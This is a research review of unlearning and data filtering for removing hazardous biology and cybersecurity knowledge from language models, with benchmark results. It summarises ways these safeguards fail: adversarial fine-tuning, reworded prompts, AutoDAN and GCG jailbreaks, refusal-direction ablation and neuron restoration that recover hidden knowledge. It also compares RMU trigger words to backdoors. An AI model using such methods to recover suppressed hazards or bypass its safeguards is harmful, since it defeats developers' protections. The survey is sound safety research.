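Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiment, however, virology text always updated its own module and also updated the general weights half the time. Updating the general weights helps the model learn virology but makes the removal less complete.

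Roland and colleagues measure knowledge with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. When only half the training text had labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with data filtering, which treats unlabelled text as safe. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM can produce five versions of a model in one training run, instead of the five runs that filtering takes.

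A simpler design did nearly as well when the labels were complete. It trains the model on safe text only, then teaches each sensitive subject to a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. But switching on several adapters at once generally made the model worse, and the adapters lost their advantage when labels were missing.

GRAM is still a research method, and Anthropic has not used it in any production models. The experiments measured how well models predict text rather than what they can help someone do. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it gives little evidence of whether GRAM would resist relearning by an attacker with a large collection of biology papers.

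### Never teaching the knowledge

Filtering the training data is conceptually the simplest option, and researchers have put it through a much longer relearning test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of key terms, and a small classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

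The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers.

These models were fairly weak, so there was less knowledge to keep out. The unfiltered one scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 83% for Qwen3.5. A stronger model might also work out some of the missing facts from what it knows about ordinary biology.

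The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool supplied. Adding Circuit Breakers helped prevent this, but O'Brien and colleagues found no defence that worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Removing a whole document because of a few problematic sentences wastes the rest of its text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It either kept the medical tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

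The replacement method worked best. With it, Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little knowledge of biology, but they could still train it to refuse medical questions. It needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model treated with RMU.

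Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for much larger models. But filtering depends on finding the unwanted text, and the developer can't restore the missing knowledge for a trusted user without training the model on it.

### Matching the method to the developer

The best choice depends mostly on whether the developer can still influence pretraining and whether outsiders will get the weights.

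| Situation | Method with the most in its favour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, private weights | RMU | Fine-tuning restores most of the knowledge |
| Finished mixture-of-experts model, weights to be released | REX | Loss of neighbouring knowledge, and partial recovery after fine-tuning |
| Finished model, a short list of facts to remove | CIR | Someone has to write clean sentences for every fact |
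| New model, one public version | Data filtering | Missed text teaches the knowledge anyway |
| New model, several versions or poor labels | GRAM or selective gradient masking | Slightly less efficient training, and no tests on very large models |

RMU takes little compute because it trains only a few layers. Fine-tuning can undo the removal, but this is less of a risk if the company keeps the weights private, and the company can also screen prompts and replies. The risk returns if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

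REX takes more compute. On Qwen3.5, separating the biology knowledge took about 270 million tokens of training, plus the cleanup. That is still far less than the 550 billion tokens used to train each *Deep Ignorance* model, so if REX were good enough, nobody would retrain a finished model just to filter its data. For a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway, filtering adds very little compute and has the best evidence of resisting deliberate retraining. Since nobody can recall weights after release, that evidence should count for more than a low WMDP score straight after unlearning.

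Developers can combine any method in the table with other safeguards. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, advises combining unlearning with careful data selection and access control, because passing current benchmarks doesn't prove that the information is unrecoverable.

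## Testing an unlearned model for damaged safe behaviour

After making a model unlearn hazardous biology, a developer usually checks that its WMDP score has fallen and that a general score such as MMLU has stayed about the same. Neither score measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests, recognises dangers or gives correct safety advice.

### Why safe behaviour may need hazardous knowledge

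A model can't warn people about a danger it doesn't recognise. If someone asks which cleaning products to combine for a stronger effect, the model has to know that some mixtures release toxic gas. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws might fail to spot or avoid similar flaws elsewhere. Developers may therefore have to leave in some of the knowledge they want to remove in order to preserve the model's safeguards.

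How much knowledge a model needs probably depends on the behaviour. It needs little knowledge of biology to refuse someone who openly asks for help with a weapon. It needs more to recognise the same aim behind a technical question, and it needs the biological facts themselves to explain what to do after an accidental exposure.

Some earlier results are consistent with this. Rathi and Radford could still train their token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, but refusing a whole subject doesn't require telling dangerous questions from useful ones. Safety advice seems more vulnerable than refusal. REX reduced Intern-S2's accuracy in biology and health subjects much more than the RMU cleanup alone did. A model that has lost that much ordinary medical knowledge will probably give worse advice about poisoning or infection, though this is an inference from exam questions.

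Barez and colleagues also describe other side effects that testing should look for. A model might rebuild a removed ability from harmless facts it has kept, or suggest a different dangerous method instead. Repeated unlearning could wear down general ability, because each round starts from a model that the previous round damaged. Combining several safety measures could add to the losses. The paper has no experiments of its own to show how often these effects happen.

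### Evidence from toxic text

The most direct evidence comes from filtering training data, not from unlearning. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which Barez and colleagues cite to support their argument, tested whether removing toxic text from training data makes models worse at identifying it. The researchers used a classifier to filter toxic documents out of C4 and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the rest. The table shows the average change compared with a model trained on all of C4.

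| Training text | Share of text kept | Identifying toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild filter | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Medium filter | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Strictest filter | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Least toxic text removed instead | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Stricter filters made the models worse at identifying toxic text, and removing the least toxic documents made them better. The amount of text doesn't explain the decline, because a separate filter for text quality kept only 45.6% of C4 and improved identification by 1.8%. The decline was modest, and most of it came from two of the four tests, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6.

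*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found less effect. It compared models trained with different shares of text from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of toxic content. The models' average scores hardly differed on a set of tasks that included ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell toxic statements from harmless ones. However, the models were weak, scoring only 31 to 33% on MMLU, and an average over many tasks could hide a change on a single task.

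ToxiGen scores also exist for models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.2% for the original Zephyr-7B and 44.7% to 46.0% for seven unlearned versions. Guessing would score about 50%, so the original model had no measurable skill to lose, and the similar scores offer little reassurance.

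The evidence shows that heavy filtering of toxic text can weaken a model's ability to recognise it. None of these experiments removed hazardous facts and then tested whether the model still recognised the hazards. Unlearning virology could plausibly weaken a model's recognition of biological dangers, but this is still an inference.

### Harmless questions that contain hazardous words

Unlearning can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to the removed knowledge. Dang and colleagues use the term retain-robustness for a model's ability to keep answering such questions correctly when they contain words from the forget set. The people asking aren't trying to attack the model and may not know that it has unlearned anything.

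To test this, they took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget set. The unlearned models did much worse, even though the change should, if anything, make a question easier, since the new answer is usually absurd. Accuracy was on average 23.3% lower than the original model's for RMU and two similar methods, and 43.3% lower for six methods based on preference training. RMU lost 19.0%, and NPO lost 27.8% or 50.9%, depending on the loss that protected the retain set.

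Dang and colleagues compare the cause to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever it sees a trigger word. RMU trains the model to produce a meaningless internal state when it reads hazardous text, and that state becomes tied to words that are common in such text. When one of these words appears in a harmless question, it can disturb the internal states the model needs to answer.

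Their theory treats the disturbance as random noise in the model's internal state. If the noise has variance η and J measures how strongly the output responds to that state, the output changes by noise with variance

η × JᵀJ

This suggests that pushing hazardous text further from its original state should make the trigger words more harmful. In experiments with RMU, larger pushes did lower accuracy on the altered questions. Deeper layers need a larger push for unlearning to work, so applying RMU to an earlier layer should help.

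The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little random noise to the states that the model has to reproduce on the retain set. Training on slightly varied states makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from trigger words. The theory estimates the chance that a trigger word no longer raises the loss as

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + s))

where ν is the variance of the added noise and s is how many times more sensitive the loss is when the word is present. If s is 1 and the two variances are equal, the chance is about 35%. Making ν four times larger than η raises it to about 42%, and no amount of noise can raise it above 50%. A higher loss doesn't always change the answer, so accuracy can recover by more than these figures might suggest.

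The noise recovered an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU and similar methods, and 51.7% for the preference methods. Recovery ranged from 18.5% for one version of NPO to 91.4% for a method that trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". For RMU itself, it was only 34.2%. The noise left WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores about the same, but too much noise lowered accuracy on the altered questions again.

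Dang and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions, but did not test refusals or safety advice. Questions about safety are especially likely to contain words from the forget set. For example, someone asking how to protect an elderly relative from a virus will probably name the virus.

### Unlearning refusals on one topic

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested whether damage to safe behaviour can spread between topics. The researchers wanted models that would answer requests on one topic, as a company might want for a security or medical product, while still refusing on others. "Emergent misalignment" usually means the spread of harmful behaviour after narrow training, but this paper's evidence for it is a fall in refusals.

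The researchers worked with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For cybersecurity, they collected 620 requests that Mistral refused and 700 that Qwen refused, then used NPO to make each model's own refusals less likely. This method doesn't require harmful answers as training data. They repeated the experiment with a broad category called "safety", using 637 requests from four public benchmarks. They kept only model versions whose accuracy on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%.

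The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused. The last two rows give over-refusal on XSTest and accuracy on MMLU.

| Topic | Mistral: original | Mistral: cybersecurity unlearned | Mistral: safety unlearned | Qwen: original | Qwen: cybersecurity unlearned | Qwen: safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
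| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Over-refusal | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 59.7 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a fairly narrow effect. The main exception was Mistral's refusal of safety requests, which fell by 30 points. Unlearning safety refusals had a much broader effect. Mistral's refusal of requests about bias fell by 57 points, and Qwen's refusal of cybersecurity requests fell by 80 points.

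After Qwen unlearned safety refusals, its MMLU score hardly changed and its over-refusal rate fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. A developer who ran only these ordinary checks would miss the damage and think the model had improved.

To explain the pattern, Mushtaq and colleagues examined the original models' internal states at layer 5. They found the main direction in which states varied across 200 requests on a topic, then measured how closely requests on other topics matched it. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with all the other topics. Refusals decreased on roughly the same topics that overlapped. This is only a correlation, based on two unlearned topics. The safety requests also came from a broad mixture of benchmarks, which could itself explain why the damage from unlearning safety spread further.

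They then tried to limit the damage by adding a retain set of ordinary instructions and refusals on the other topics. With safety refusals unlearned, Mistral's refusal of cybersecurity requests returned to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, but its refusal of requests about bias recovered only to 56.5%, compared with 96.5% originally. Qwen recovered to 55% on cybersecurity and 70% on bias, well short of its original 93% and 100%.

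Fine-tuning on harmful answers caused similar damage, so the problem isn't specific to unlearning. The retain set worked better with fine-tuning. It brought Mistral's refusal of requests about bias back to 96%, but refusal of cybersecurity requests rose past its original level to 99%. Fine-tuning also reduced general ability more than unlearning did, particularly in Qwen, whose MMLU score fell to 63%.

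All these experiments targeted refusal itself, so they don't show that unlearning hazardous facts has the same effect. RMU, for example, trains on text about biology or hacking, not on the model's refusals. Still, adding refusals on several topics to the retain set would be an easy precaution for any unlearning method. Dang and colleagues' retain set, for example, was Wikipedia text, which doesn't train a model to refuse.

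### Unlearning as safety training

Other researchers use unlearning to make models safer, with some success. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CKU, a method that trains models not to write harmful answers. CKU uses SNIP scores on ordinary instructions to rank the neurons in selected feed-forward layers by usefulness, and freezes the top 80%. It then applies gradient ascent to harmful answers to 520 AdvBench requests, stopping once the loss on those answers reaches a set limit to prevent runaway training.

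They tested the models with several kinds of attack designed to defeat refusal. The table shows some of the harmful compliance rates.

| Test | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: CKU | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: CKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN attack, AdvBench requests | 20.8% | 6.5% | 18.7% | 6.0% |
| AutoDAN attack, new requests | 27.1% | 12.7% | 24.5% | 9.8% |
| GCG attack, AdvBench requests | 11.5% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
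| Changed sampling settings, no system prompt | 92.0% | 71.0% | 91.0% | 69.0% |

General accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.54% to 57.51% on Llama 2 and from 61.24% to 61.18% on Llama 3. The protection extended to requests that weren't in the training data. But both models still complied with about 70% of requests when testers changed the sampling settings and left out the system prompt. Ordinary safety fine-tuning also did better against the GCG attack, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 1.9%.

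Freezing random neurons in Llama 2, rather than neurons chosen by SNIP, raised the compliance rate under GCG from 1.2% to 2.2% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. Li, Shi and colleagues describe this as a considerable loss of performance, which overstates how much the choice of neurons mattered.

They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance and reported no test of over-refusal. CKU may therefore have made the models more likely to refuse in general. Scores for open-ended answers to ordinary requests stayed about the same, but that doesn't rule out over-refusal.

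Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, try to make this kind of safety training last. They argue that unlearning often recruits idle weights to suppress a harmful answer while leaving the weights that produce it in place. Later training can then undo the suppression. Their method, FDCU, makes the usual unlearning update smaller for two kinds of weight:

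update = unlearning gradient × 1/(1 + 50f) × 1/(1 + 20h)

Here f is the weight's importance on ordinary text, and h is 0 if the weight helps produce the harmful text and 1 if it doesn't. A weight with f = 0.1 gets about 17% of the usual update if h = 0 and 0.8% if h = 1. The paper describes changes to weights that don't help produce the harmful text as prohibited, but the formula only makes those changes 21 times smaller.

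The table shows the share of adversarial harmful requests that each model refused, before and after retraining.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6% → 70.7% | 62.9% → 54.8% | 67.4% → 56.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 86.9% → 78.6% | 79.6% → 57.7% | 84.3% → 62.8% |
| CKU | 93.5% → 80.3% | 87.7% → 81.1% | 88.9% → 79.1% |
| CIR | 93.0% → 91.5% | 90.5% → 89.5% | 88.8% → 87.7% |
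| FDCU | 93.9% → 91.7% | 91.0% → 88.6% | 89.1% → 87.9% |

FDCU lasted much better than CKU or plain gradient ascent, but was barely distinguishable from CIR. It lowered Llama 3's average harmfulness score from 2.19 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score rose only to 1.28 after retraining. MMLU accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.8%. The protection seems to last because FDCU restricts the unhelpful weights. Without that restriction, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate after retraining was 81.2% instead of 88.6%.

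Li, Li and colleagues also identified refusals by looking for refusal words and did not report over-refusal. In a separate experiment, they used FDCU to remove hazardous facts, which lowered Llama 3's WMDP biology score to 31.9%. They then measured general ability and fluency, but not refusal. Combining the two experiments would have directly tested whether safe behaviour depends on hazardous knowledge.

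*DualOptim+* (2026) does test for over-refusal. It treats safety training as a form of unlearning, using 2,000 safety instructions as the forget set and 20,000 ordinary ones as the retain set, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than other methods. But the training is ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of removing knowledge.

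These successes are compatible with the concern about lost knowledge. Training a model not to write harmful answers can make it refuse more often, even if removing facts about hazards would make it worse at recognising hazards.

### A test set for unlearned models

A test for damaged safe behaviour should give the original and unlearned models the same prompts in five categories.

| Category | Prompts | Sign of damage |
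|---|---|---|
| Refusal by topic | Harmful requests on the removed subject and on unrelated ones | Fewer refusals on any topic, even if the average holds |
| Hazard recognition | Situations, instructions or code, some dangerous and some safe | More missed dangers or false alarms |
| Safety advice | Questions about first aid, storage, exposure or fixing security flaws | Wrong, vague or missing advice |
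| Harmless questions with forget-set words | The same questions with and without the words | Lower accuracy when the words are present |
| Over-refusal | XSTest, plus harmless questions about the removed subject | More refusals of harmless questions |

To test refusal by topic, testers can reuse the datasets that Mushtaq and colleagues chose, which include CyberSecEval for cybersecurity, ToxiGen for toxicity, BBQ for bias, and Do Not Answer for privacy, medical and legal questions. Each topic needs enough prompts for its own paired comparison, as in the tests of pruned models. Mushtaq and colleagues used only 100 prompts for cybersecurity, which is enough to detect a fall of 80 points but not a fall of three or four.

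Testing hazard recognition and safety advice will probably require new questions written by specialists. The questions should ask whether something is dangerous and how to stay safe, without asking for details that would help someone cause harm. Specialists should also grade the answers, because a model that has lost the relevant facts may still write fluently and confidently. A judge model that checks only for refusals and answers to harmful requests would miss an answer that wrongly calls a toxic mixture safe.

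Testers who insert forget-set words into questions should try several, since Dang and colleagues' main test used only one. They should also try equally unusual words from outside the forget set. If both kinds of word lower accuracy by the same amount, the model is just sensitive to strange wording. MMLU's college biology and computer security questions are also useful because they naturally contain vocabulary from the subjects developers most often remove.

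As with pruned models, testers should label meaningless replies separately from refusals, because a meaningless reply contains neither dangerous help nor a warning.

A third model would help find the cause of any damage. The tester can make it by using the same unlearning method, with about the same amount of training, to remove knowledge of a harmless subject, such as the history of a sport. If this model also refuses fewer harmful requests, the method is probably damaging refusal. If only the model that unlearned hazardous facts refuses fewer, the missing knowledge is the more likely cause.

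## Checking whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

A model can fail the WMDP questions and still contain the answers. Unlearning sometimes leaves knowledge in the weights but makes it hard to extract, which researchers call suppression. RMU is a likely example because it leaves the later layers intact. Suppression may be enough if a company keeps its weights private, but it is much less reassuring once the weights are public.

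### Standards of removal

Papers that report successful removal can mean quite different things by it.

| Standard | How to test it | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | Ask the model questions such as those in WMDP | Knowledge that appears when the question takes another form |
| Resistance to prompting | Reword the questions or add text around them | Knowledge that none of the tested prompts reach |
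| No internal trace | Search the model's internal states for the answers, or undo the changes that unlearning made there | Knowledge in a form that the search can't read |
| Resistance to relearning | Train the model further and see whether the knowledge returns | Knowledge that this particular training doesn't restore |
| Match with a retrained model | Compare with a model trained without the data | Knowledge that the model also got from other data |

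The first four rows run roughly from the weakest test to the strongest. Matching a retrained model is more of a definition than a test, and researchers can rarely check it directly for large models.

### Certified unlearning

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates three goals of unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set. Approximate unlearning removes the statistical influence of the forget set, under a definition similar to that of differential privacy. Heuristic unlearning aims only for a model that no longer produces the unwanted content. Methods such as RMU and NPO are heuristic when developers use them on hazardous knowledge.

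Certified unlearning comes with a mathematical proof that the result is close to a retrained model. In the usual definition, for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. The guarantee covers every test that anyone could run on the weights, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

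Proofs that a model has unlearned data are hard to get for large language models. They need a limit on how much the weights would differ if the model had been trained without that data. Mathematicians can calculate a useful limit for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, but the loss of a large network doesn't have that shape. Many certified methods also add random noise to the weights to cover any remaining difference, and a loose limit would require so much noise that it would ruin the model. Developers can't easily check the result by experiment either, because they would have to pretrain the model without the data.

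One form of exact unlearning takes less compute than retraining everything. The developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data, then retrains only the models whose parts contained the forget set. This suits a request to delete one person's records, but virology is probably spread over most of the parts, so removing it would mean retraining most of the models.

Even a perfect unlearning guarantee would cover only the listed data, not the knowledge itself. A model retrained without a document may learn the same fact from another document or infer it from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related facts left in a model can support this inference even when the target fact seems to be gone.

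A model that never had the knowledge can also acquire it later. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that filtering the training data of protein models was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. So it makes little sense to require that an unlearned model never relearn. A fairer requirement is that it relearns the knowledge no faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

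### Forget quality

The TOFU benchmark makes it practical to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. It contains 20 questions about each of 200 authors, who are invented so that no model has learned about them beforehand. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the authors, then make it unlearn some of them. They compare it with a second model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Repeating a short fine-tuning run takes much less compute than repeating pretraining.

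For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

where each probability is first adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that knows the author gives a low ratio, and a model that doesn't gives one nearer to 1.

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the model that never saw the authors. The test compares the share of ratios below every possible cut-off in the two models and takes the largest gap. A forget quality near 1 means the test found no evidence that the two sets of ratios differ.

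A high forget quality score is weak evidence of forgetting when the test has few questions. The smallest TOFU task removes two authors, which gives 40 questions. A largest gap of 5 questions out of 40 gives a forget quality of 0.919, and a gap of 12 still gives 0.054. The score drops below the usual threshold of 0.05 only when the gap reaches 13. Another limitation is that forget quality measures the probabilities of prepared answers, not what the model writes when someone asks.

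There is no equally convenient reference for hazardous knowledge, because models learn it during pretraining. For biology, the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are probably the closest substitute.

### Low benchmark scores

An unlearned model may score 25% on WMDP because it has lost the knowledge, but it may also have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested a version of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned biology with RMU. Only about 40% of its replies were one of the letters A to D. They scored each of the other replies as a random guess, which brought the total to about 30%. On the questions it answered with a letter, the model got about 40% right. (Those questions may have been easier or less hazardous than the rest.)

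*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice scores may hide what a model writes freely. A model that can no longer choose the right letter might still explain a procedure it was supposed to forget when asked an open question.

Plain questions can rule out an unlearning method, since a model that answers them well has clearly not forgotten, but a low score can't establish that the knowledge has been removed.

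### Rewording the questions

Jang and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods with reworded biology questions. They turned questions into conversations or poems, translated them, replaced the technical terms, or put unrelated filler text in front. RMU and TAR, which trains a model to withstand tampering, resisted these changes well, but ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) did not. The ELM model scored around 30% on the original questions and 57.3% with filler text in a particular language, compared with 66.5% for the model before unlearning.

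TAR's resistance to prompts came with a loss of general ability, so part of its low score could reflect a weaker model. Jang and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which methods that preserve general ability stay vulnerable to prompts. Their results only partly support this, because RMU and two other methods preserved general ability and were no easier to get around with prompts.

In a newer study, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues found much more leakage. Microsoft Research published a summary, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods.

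Two of the six methods change only the prompt, not the weights. Their forget quality was already poor with 2 forgotten authors and fell to 0.006 or less with 20. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran their attack tests only on the four methods that change the weights. A second model wrote prompts of eight kinds, such as role-play and false claims of authority, and rewrote the ones that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

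| Method | Forget quality | Leakage, all prompts | Leakage, direct questions | Leakage, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5% | not reported | not reported |

(SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.)

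The third column of numbers is the most surprising because the direct prompts, which did little more than ask for a full factual answer, worked about as well as the more elaborate ones. Some replies are hard to explain without stored knowledge. One AltPO model named the literary prize that an invented author had won, and one NPO model repeated a long sentence about another author's parents word for word.

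However, the leakage rates are probably too high, and nobody can tell by how much. Gupta and colleagues checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge was wrong about three. Two of the seven replies it flagged as leaks were not leaks, and it missed one real leak. In one of the false leaks, the model gave incorrect jobs for an author's parents, and the judge scored the reply 0.739. Rewriting each failed prompt until the judge flags a leak gives false leaks more chances to occur.

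Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. The study doesn't report a leakage rate for a model that never saw the authors. If that rate were 10%, the unlearning methods would have failed badly, but if it were 60%, they would look much better. The test also covered only two authors and 40 questions.

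Gupta and colleagues also asked the questions in seven other languages and measured only 2.95% leakage, based on word overlap with the reference answer. If the models replied in Arabic or Japanese, a correct answer could share almost no words with an English reference, so the low figure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Prompt tests can prove that a model still has the knowledge if the model gives a correct answer that is too specific to guess. A model that reveals nothing in these tests may still reveal the knowledge when given other prompts.

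### Looking inside the model

Someone with access to the model's weights can look for the knowledge directly. One simple way is probing, which here means using a classifier to predict the right answer from the model's internal states. Jang and colleagues got no useful information from probes after RMU. With ELM, the filler text that restored the model's answers also restored the probes' accuracy.

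A failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from 2024, found that RMU mostly works by adding "junk" to the model's internal states when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk largely made the model coherent again. A probe that reads the altered states fails, even though the weights that would produce the answer may be intact.

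*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* applied a similar repair to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The repair takes the average difference between the original and unlearned models' internal states on hazardous text, then removes that direction from the unlearned model. For the model unlearned with RMU, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% before unlearning. Removing random directions had no such effect, and MMLU scores stayed flat. Removing a direction doesn't add biology knowledge, so this is good evidence that much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

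The same project tested whether the models were refusing to answer. In a model trained with a variant of RMU, removing the direction that controls refusal cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but left biology accuracy unchanged. At least in that model, refusal wasn't what hid the knowledge.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the neurons of public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

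Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the 23 scored close to 25% on the ordinary test. These figures come from *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

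This goes further than Jang and colleagues' check of probabilities, which covered only the letters A to D and found little knowledge beyond what the models' written answers showed. A model that has trouble choosing the right letter can still rank the text of the right answer first. The count of 14 needs a baseline, because wording alone can make a right answer more likely, and even a model never trained on cybersecurity would rank some right answers first.

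According to 新智元, the models hid their knowledge in two main ways.

With some methods, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the model's calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test belonged to this group, and this explanation agrees with Dang and colleagues' comparison of RMU to a backdoor. When Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction from the internal states with two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions with the right answer in first place rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

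Other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, block the answer near the output. The right answer seems to form partway through the layers, but other answers outrank it just before the end. These methods made neurons that are active on every kind of text fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or up to several hundred times with TAR. In a few models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

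TAR held up well when Jang and colleagues reworded biology questions, but in another study, on cybersecurity, it appears to block answers that the model still produces internally. Although the two studies used different models and subjects, resisting prompts does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

Internal tests require access to the unlearned model's weights, and tests that compare states or neurons also require the original model. A developer has both, and anyone else can download both if the two models are public.

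### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning tests give the attacker the most freedom, because training can change any weight. If the tester retrains the model on the removed text and then tests it on the same facts, the model might pass because it has just learned them, rather than because the knowledge was still there.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this by holding some facts back:

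1. Divide the facts to be removed into two groups, so that knowing one group doesn't help anyone guess the other.
2. Make the model unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on the first group only.
4. Test it on the second group.

Testing whether fine-tuning recovers hidden knowledge requires unrelated facts, such as strangers' birthdays, because a model can't infer one from another. If fine-tuning on 80 of 100 birthdays brings back the other 20, those 20 must already have been in the weights. With related facts, a model might infer the answer instead. If it is retrained on a virus's family and symptoms, for example, it might work out how the virus spreads, whether or not it had known this before.

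For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. On multiple-choice questions, this ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 25%, the level expected from pure guessing, still has 42% of its original accuracy. If retraining raises its accuracy to 53%, the ratio is 88%, but the model has recovered about four-fifths of its original above-chance accuracy.

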